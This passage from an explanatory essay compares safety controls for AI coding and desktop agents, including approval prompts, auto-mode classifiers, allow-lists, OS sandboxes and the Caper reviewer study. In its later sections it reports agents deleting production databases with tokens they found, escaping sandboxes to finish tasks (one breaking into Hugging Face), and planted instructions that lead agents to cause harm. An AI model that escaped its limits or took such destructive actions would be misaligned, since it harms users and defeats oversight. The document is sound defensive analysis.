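*Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because auto mode doesn't review some file edits.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could lead to harm, such as deleted data or a leaked password. The harm could come from planted instructions, a mistake by the agent, or a request made dangerous by the state of the project. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% with no approval to 14.8%, but it also reduced the share that the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 44.0%.

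The comparison isn't exact, because the agent without approval ran in different software. Both the agent and the classifier also used models from other companies, so Anthropic's own models might do better. Each system attempted each task only once.

In a second set of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote an important file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without approval. A better model might not fix this weakness. In one case, the user asked for `make migrate`, a command to update a database. Auto mode allowed it, and the command also deleted three of the database's tables, though nothing in its name suggested it would.

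Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. For `make migrate`, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database.

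With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm. The tests also included a harmless version of each tool, with the same request and command. The reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions when it saw only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it also saw the report. Without the report, the reviewer could be strict but couldn't tell dangerous tools from safe ones.

These results come from the team that built Caper and extended the second set of tasks, so others need to confirm them. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, such as a message to a customer.

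The reviewer in this experiment was a model, but the same information should help a person. A prompt that read "deletes 214 files, 3 of them not saved in Git" would let a user who can't read terminal commands make a sensible decision. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed.

### Does a warning shift the blame?

One could object that warnings protect the company more than the user. If a vendor ships an ability it knows to be risky and makes users click through a warning first, it can answer later complaints by saying that the user agreed. But the vendor designed the agent and may have seen it fail thousands of times, so it knows much more about the risk than a user who has read a one-sentence warning. Frequent prompts make this worse, because the vendor can present every accident as something the user approved, even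 though it could have predicted that people would stop reading the prompts.

Defenders of warnings reply that people can't make an informed choice about a risk nobody tells them about. OpenAI defends its labels this way, arguing that some users may be comfortable with the risks and should be able to decide for themselves. Someone with a spare laptop and no private files may reasonably turn on an ability that an accountant should leave off, and the vendor doesn't know which of them is reading the screen. Without the warning, both would face the same risk but know less about it.

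The reply justifies informing users, but not relying on them to prevent the harm. The warning "Can read or write any file" helps a user choose between approving Finder and moving the photo themselves. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` offers no such help, and the user's click is poor evidence that they accepted what the script did. The objection is strongest when the vendor could have made the mistake harmless with little effort. Railway, for example, gave its customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume through a program, instead of warning them more clearly that the deletion was final.

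## How lists and switches compare with sandboxing

Railway's 48-hour period protects its customers even if nobody recognises a mistake beforehand. A sandbox gives an agent's user a similar advantage. The operating system limits the files and network connections a command can reach, so the user doesn't have to spot one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

### How the operating system checks a command

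Suppose an agent is working in a folder called `shop` and runs `python cleanup.py`, a script it has just written to delete temporary files. One path in the script is wrong and points to the user's photos. The text of the command gives no sign of this, so an allow-list with the rule `python *` would let the script delete them. In a sandbox, the outcome is different:

1. Before the command starts, the agent's software gives the operating system a set of limits. In this case, the process may write only in `shop` and may not use the network.
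2. Python starts under these limits and runs the script.
3. To delete a file, Python has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel compares the file's location with the limits. It deletes the temporary files in `shop`, but refuses to delete the photos and returns an error.
5. If the script starts another program, the same limits apply to that program and to anything it starts in turn.

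These steps do not depend on how the command is worded. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a guide to the sandbox in Claude Code, notes that the limits therefore hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

Claude Code limits network access by sending the traffic of sandboxed commands through a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests only to approved domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. A command with free network access could upload any private file it can read, and a command that can write to any file could undo the network limit.

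Agent sandboxes usually restrict writing much more than reading, because programs need to read libraries and settings from all over the disk. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read nearly the whole computer, including the files that hold developers' login details for Amazon's cloud services. Users can block the folders containing such files, but they have to know that the sandbox leaves them readable.

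### Mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows

On macOS, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed all use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that applies a profile of permitted operations to a process and its children. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it, as Haugland (2026) notes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* when explaining why Cursor chose it.

Claude Code, Codex and Zed use Bubblewrap on Linux. It starts a command with its own view of the file system, in which most folders can be read-only. Cursor instead combines Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts access to files, with seccomp, which blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

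Windows has fewer ready-made parts for sandboxing agents. According to Haugland, most of its sandboxing features suit browsers but do not support general developer tools. Claude Code, Cursor and Zed therefore run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. Codex has its own native Windows sandbox. UiPath, a maker of automation software, uses a Windows feature called AppContainer to confine the shell commands of its desktop agent, Delegate.

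A *virtual machine* gives the agent a simulated computer with its own kernel, so the agent's commands don't directly access the user's kernel. Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they start slowly and use a lot of memory. Anthropic accepted those drawbacks for Cowork. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the typical Cowork user isn't a developer and can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a limit that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

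### Codex's three modes

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common sandbox modes for Codex:

- In `read-only` mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- In `workspace-write` mode, the default for local work, it can edit files in the *workspace* (normally the current folder) and run routine commands there.
- In `danger-full-access` mode, it has no sandbox limits on files or the network.

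A separate setting determines when Codex asks for approval. A user can turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox, for example to have Codex analyse a project overnight in `read-only` mode. Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits.

In `workspace-write` mode, commands have no network access unless the user turns it on. According to OpenAI, turning it on lets commands reach any destination. To allow only a few domains, the user has to enable a second feature, which is off by default. A developer who turns on network access to install one package may therefore give every later command access to the whole internet.

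The `.git` folder stays read-only even though it is inside the workspace, so a command that empties the project can't destroy the earlier versions Git keeps there. At startup, Codex recommends `workspace-write` for folders under version control and `read-only` for others, which fits the test of reversibility.

OpenAI also runs Codex in the cloud, where each task has two phases. In the set-up phase, the software can use the network to install what the project needs. It then removes any secrets the user configured for set-up before the agent starts work. The agent is offline by default.

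### Zed's sandbox, on by default

Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned on the agent's sandbox for all users in version 1.14. The company argues that an agent cannot be trusted to work out whether the user would want an action, and that a sandbox is the best way to constrain the agent until someone solves this problem.

Zed's *Sandboxing* sets out the default limits. A terminal command can read most of the disk, write in the open project folders and use a temporary folder. It can't write to `.git` or anywhere else, and it has no network access. The network limits also cover the agent's tool for downloading web pages, but not its file-editing tool or agents from other companies that run inside Zed.

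When the agent needs more access, Zed shows a prompt that names the website or folder and gives the agent's reason. The user can allow access for one action, for the rest of the conversation or always. Such a prompt is often easier to judge than a command. For example, someone who has never used a terminal can decide whether an agent fixing a web page needs to write to their Documents folder.

Git is an exception, because no approval makes `.git` writable inside the sandbox. Some of the files there can cause programs to run later, outside the sandbox. To let the agent commit its work from the terminal, the user has to let the command run without a sandbox.

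### Six errors and five controls

The table shows how each control, used alone, handles six errors, several of which resemble the incidents described earlier. "Unsaved work" means changes not committed to Git.

| Error | Default-off switch | Command list | Scheme list | Approval prompt | Sandbox without network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files outside the project | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | May stop it | Stops it |
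| Deleting unsaved work inside the project | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | May stop it | No effect |
| Deleting remote branches | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | May stop it | Stops it |
| Erasing a production database with a stored credential | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Unlikely to stop it | Stops it |
| Sending an email by a wrong click | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Unlikely to stop it | No effect |
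| Opening a link that starts another program | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | May stop it | No effect |

These verdicts depend on how someone has set up each control:

- The switch turns off the ability that the error requires, and the agent has no other tool that does the same thing.
- The command list allows only `ls`, `grep`, `git status` and `npm test`, and the software refuses everything else.
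- The scheme list allows only `https`, `http` and `mailto`.
- The prompt shows the command, app or link, and the user reads it.
- The sandbox covers shell commands, which can read the whole disk but write only in the project folder, and nobody has granted an exception.

The switch looks best in the table because an agent can't misuse an ability it doesn't have. But developers usually turn on the shell, and the switch then no longer prevents the first four errors. The switch for screen control is more likely to stay off and keep preventing the wrong click. The scheme list affects only the last error, since the other five don't involve opening a link.

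**Files outside the project.** An agent meant to delete the folder `build` might instead run `rm -r ../build`, which would delete a folder of the same name one level up. The command list blocks this because `rm` isn't on it, and the sandbox blocks it because the folder is outside the project. A user who reads the prompt may notice the two dots. The sandbox is more reliable because it still protects the folder if `npm test`, which the command list allows, runs a script containing the same mistake.

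**Uncommitted work inside the project.** The agent tries to run `rm cart.js`, which would delete a file the developer has been editing since morning. The command list again refuses `rm`. The sandbox allows it, because the agent must be able to change files in the project. The prompt names the file, but the user may not remember that it contains uncommitted work. If the agent overwrote the file with its editing tool instead, the command list would not stop it either.

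An agent tries to delete a remote branch by running `git push origin --delete old-design`. The allow-list doesn't permit the command because it contains only `git status`, and in the sandbox the command fails because Git can't reach the server. An approval prompt would show the branch's name but not whether a colleague still needs it.

**The production database.** As in the PocketOS case, the agent finds an access token in a file and uses it to send a request to delete the production database. The agent can find the token under either the command list or the sandbox, because `grep` is on the list and the sandbox permits reading. Both then stop the request, since the list includes no command for sending it and the sandbox has no network access. The prompt is unlikely to help if the request identifies the database only by a long code.

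An agent with screen control can click Send on an unfinished email by mistake. Neither the allow-list nor the sandbox would stop it, because the click involves no shell command. The approval prompt wouldn't stop it either, because the user already answered it when the agent first needed the mail program.

The agent's link-opening tool receives `shortcuts://run-shortcut?name=Tidy`, which starts a saved automation. The scheme list blocks it. The command list and the sandbox don't apply, because this tool doesn't use the shell. Prompting the user helps if they know what the "Tidy" shortcut does. If the agent tried to open the link with a shell command instead, the command list would block it, and so would some sandboxes. On a Mac, for example, Zed blocks the system service that sandboxed commands could use to start other programs.

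A sandbox limits where an action's effects can land, and a command list limits which actions the agent can try. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* makes a similar distinction between approval, which determines whether an action can run without confirmation, and sandboxing, which determines what a process can access once it runs. Neither a list nor a sandbox can detect whether the user wanted a permitted action. For example, `rm cart.js` is correct if the user asked the agent to remove the old shopping cart and a serious mistake if they asked it to fix the cart, but the command and its location are the same in both cases.

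Some vendors consider sandboxes a replacement for detailed lists. Cursor built its sandbox instead of extremely granular allow-lists, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*. Zed argues that detailed rules can guide a well-behaved agent but fail against a moderately sophisticated attacker. That argument is weaker when the risk is model error, and the rule helps in the `cart.js` case while the sandbox doesn't.

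An allow-list can also weaken a sandbox. In Codex and Cursor, a command on the allow-list runs outside the sandbox, so adding `rm` to the list would leave files outside the project protected by neither control.

### Damage inside the permitted folder

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude could still damage files in the folder a Cowork user has shared, and says the virtual machine is there to keep the damage from going further. How much this helps depends on the folder. If a user shares only `Invoices 2026`, a mistake can affect a year of invoices. If they share their whole Documents folder for convenience, the sandbox protects almost none of their documents, even when it works as designed.

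Wu and colleagues show how a routine command can do such damage. In many software projects, `make clean` deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but its effect depends on a file of instructions called a Makefile. In their example, one project's Makefile deletes only the `build` folder, while another's deletes the source code and the `.git` folder. A sandbox that keeps `.git` read-only, as in Codex and Zed, would save the committed versions of the source code, but not anything written since the last commit.

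In Cowork, an organisation or user can make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option suits an agent that files new invoices and doesn't need to delete old ones. It may not prevent every loss, though, because an agent that can write to an existing file can usually replace its contents.

Another approach is to make changes reversible. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can undo a command's changes to files. Caper, built by Wu and colleagues, also restores the earlier state after a bad command. Unlike a simple limit on folders, both systems need someone or something to recognise that a change was bad.

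A mistake can also start inside the sandbox and do its damage later. Suppose the agent writes a new Makefile with a wrong path. The sandbox confines the deletion to the project if the agent runs it, but if the user runs `make clean` the next day in an ordinary terminal, the command has the user's full rights and can delete the photos. Zed warns about such delayed effects from malicious agents, but an honest mistake would do the same harm. It helps to review the agent's changes before running them, which a sandbox can't do.

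### Actions through approved services

The conclusions about remote branches and the production database depend on the agent having no network access, which many ordinary tasks require. A developer who wants the agent to upload its work has to allow access to GitHub, and that also allows requests to delete branches. Someone who lets an agent deploy an app through Railway would likewise allow access to the domain that accepts deletion requests.

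Anthropic concluded from a report about Cowork that allowing a domain grants every function available there. Cowork needs access to Anthropic's own servers, so their domain was on its allow-list. The report showed that someone could use that domain to move a user's files to another account. Anthropic had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

It is therefore safer to check what a request does as well as where it goes. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy checks each Git operation, for example to ensure that the agent pushes only to the branch set for the task. The user's real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox, and the proxy attaches it after the check. Anthropic designed this to protect users from compromised code, but it should also stop the agent from deleting a colleague's branch by mistake. However, someone has to build such a check for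 each service.

Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also helps with the database error. Cowork leaves them in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. If PocketOS's token had been stored somewhere similar, the agent could not have come across it while trying to fix a login problem. This protection fails if the user has also saved a copy in the shared folder, which is roughly how the PocketOS agent found its token.

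### Screen control

Anthropic states that computer use "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications". This is hard to change because the applications the agent clicks in are not its own processes. A mail program, for example, normally runs with the user's full rights and its own network connection, so limits on the agent's shell commands do not affect it.

Running the entire desktop in a virtual machine would protect files on the real computer, but it would not stop the agent from sending an email by mistake. The agent can send email only if the mail program in the virtual machine has an account and a network connection, and these also allow mistaken emails to go out. Cutting off the network would prevent that, but it would also make the mail program useless.

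For browser agents, it may be more useful to place limits on the messages the browser sends to a website. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks these messages. A click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning, but the resulting message identifies the action, such as posting a comment. The system needs each site's developers to describe what its messages do, and ordinary desktop programs have no equivalent layer to inspect.

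Products that let an agent run shell commands and operate the screen usually control the two abilities separately. In UiPath's Delegate, the sandbox and list of permitted folders apply to shell commands, while separate lists determine which apps and websites the agent may operate on screen. A user who has turned on the sandbox could easily assume that it also restricts what the agent does on screen.

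### When an agent gets out

The table also assumes that the agent cannot escape the sandbox. But sandboxes can contain bugs, and agents sometimes get around a limit while trying to finish a legitimate task. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox for this reason. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent system escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

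Neither source gives a rate, so it isn't clear how often users should expect this. An agent that gets a path wrong will almost never break out of the sandbox, because the kernel returns an error. The risk comes from overeager behaviour, when an agent treats that error as a problem to solve. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. A sandbox that was adequate for one model may therefore need more testing with the next.

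### Do sandboxes reduce interruptions?

Anthropic wrote in an October 2025 article that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. It repeated the figure in *How we contain Claude across products*. Neither article gives the number of people or sessions, or explains how Anthropic made the comparison.

Haugland reports a smaller effect in Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The article includes a chart but no sample size or method. If users choose whether to turn on the sandbox, those who do may give the agent different work from those who don't.

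Anthropic counted permission prompts among its own employees, while Cursor counted stops, so the two figures don't show that Claude Code's sandbox is twice as good. The starting points probably differed too. At the time, Claude Code asked before nearly every command that could change something, so it had more prompts to remove than a product that already ran more commands without asking.

Both figures measure convenience, not harm prevented. Fewer prompts could even mean more damage to project files, because in Claude Code's *auto-allow* mode, sandboxed commands run without approval, including most of those that change or delete files in the project. Out of 100 commands that once needed approval, 84 might now run without review, and one of them might be `rm cart.js`, which the sandbox would not block and the user would no longer have the chance to stop.

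That chance may have been small. In the test that Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default, people caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and they did worse as the number of prompts grew. The remaining 16 prompts would mostly concern access outside the sandbox, where a mistake can do more damage, and the user may read them more carefully. The figures on interruptions don't show whether this would outweigh the lost review of commands inside the project.

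Claude Code also has a mode that keeps the normal prompts while the sandbox is on. This protects `cart.js` better, at least while the user is paying attention, but brings back most of the prompts that auto-allow mode removes. In auto-allow mode, deny rules still apply, and the software still asks before running an `rm` command that targets the home folder or another critical location.

### What a sandbox costs

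Sandboxing can add very little computing time. Wang and Zheng measured about 5 milliseconds of extra start-up time per command on their workstation, and a database program ran at its normal speed inside their sandbox. Virtual machines add more overhead and can also fail to start. In the first version of Cowork, the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine, so the user couldn't use Cowork at all when that happened. Anthropic later moved the agent out of the virtual machine, so that only the code it runs is still inside.

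Sandboxing is easy to set up on a Mac, where Seatbelt is already present. On Linux, Claude Code users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security policy change before Bubblewrap works. On Windows, users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, where sandboxed commands can't start Windows programs.

A sandbox may give the user no protection if its set-up is incomplete. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, by default it shows a warning and runs commands without it. Zed may do the same. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that an agent's sandbox may fall back silently when a developer runs the agent inside a container, a packaged environment that can lack the system features the sandbox needs. Administrators can set Claude Code not to start at all if the sandbox is unavailable. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would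 make this the normal behaviour, but the product then wouldn't work on some machines until someone fixed the set-up.

A working sandbox also breaks legitimate tasks, such as tests that need to download a file or builds that write to a folder outside the project. In May 2026, users on the Cursor forum reported that sandboxed commands couldn't look up website addresses, that the shell failed to start on a new version of macOS, and that a search tool malfunctioned. These reports don't show how common the failures are, since people rarely post about a sandbox that works.

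Agents need to understand the limits too. In Cursor's internal tests, agents often kept rerunning a blocked command without requesting more access. Haugland writes that Cursor changed the error messages to name the limit responsible and, in some cases, suggest that the agent ask for wider permissions. Agents then recovered much better. But each suggestion leads to another request, and a user who wants the task finished has an incentive to approve it.

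Anthropic has called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. This can tempt users to switch the sandbox off or run everything outside it. Codex has a single setting for full access, which was on during the home folder deletions that OpenAI acknowledged. Switching off UiPath's Windows sandbox has a similar effect, because commands then run with the user's full rights.

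Many people don't use a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. The main obstacles included difficult set-up and sharing files with the sandbox. He recruited people through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and a university course, and describes the result as anecdotal. He was also developing his own sandbox. Some Codex users may have had a sandbox without realising it, because OpenAI turns it on by default.

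Cursor's figure also supports this. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in its sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while Codex and Zed turn theirs on by default. Because people tend to keep default settings, having the sandbox on by default is safer, provided it doesn't interfere so often that users look for the setting to turn it off.

### No direct comparison yet

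As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested agents on the same tasks under a switch, an allow-list and a sandbox in turn. The table's verdicts are therefore based on how the controls work, and nobody has measured how often each error occurs under each control.

The closest test is by Wu and colleagues, who compared several ways of approving commands on the same 682 tasks. Every task ran in a container with no network access, so the run without approval in effect tested a sandbox alone. In that run, 19.7% of tasks still ended in harm. Under the six existing systems for approving or reversing commands, the rate ranged from 14.8% to 21.2%. The highest rate may exceed the rate without approval only by chance, because each system attempted each task once. Caper, which bases its decisions on what a command actually changed, had a rate of 6.7%.

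These results support the conclusion about unsaved work, because much of the harm happened among files the agent had permission to change. They don't show how much harm the container prevented, because nobody ran the tasks without one. The tasks also overstate the everyday risk, because each one contains something a careless agent could damage, and in 275 of the 682 the danger comes from planted instructions rather than an error. Unwanted network traffic is the concern in 66 tasks, including 37 of those with planted instructions, and a sandbox without a connection would presumably have blocked it.
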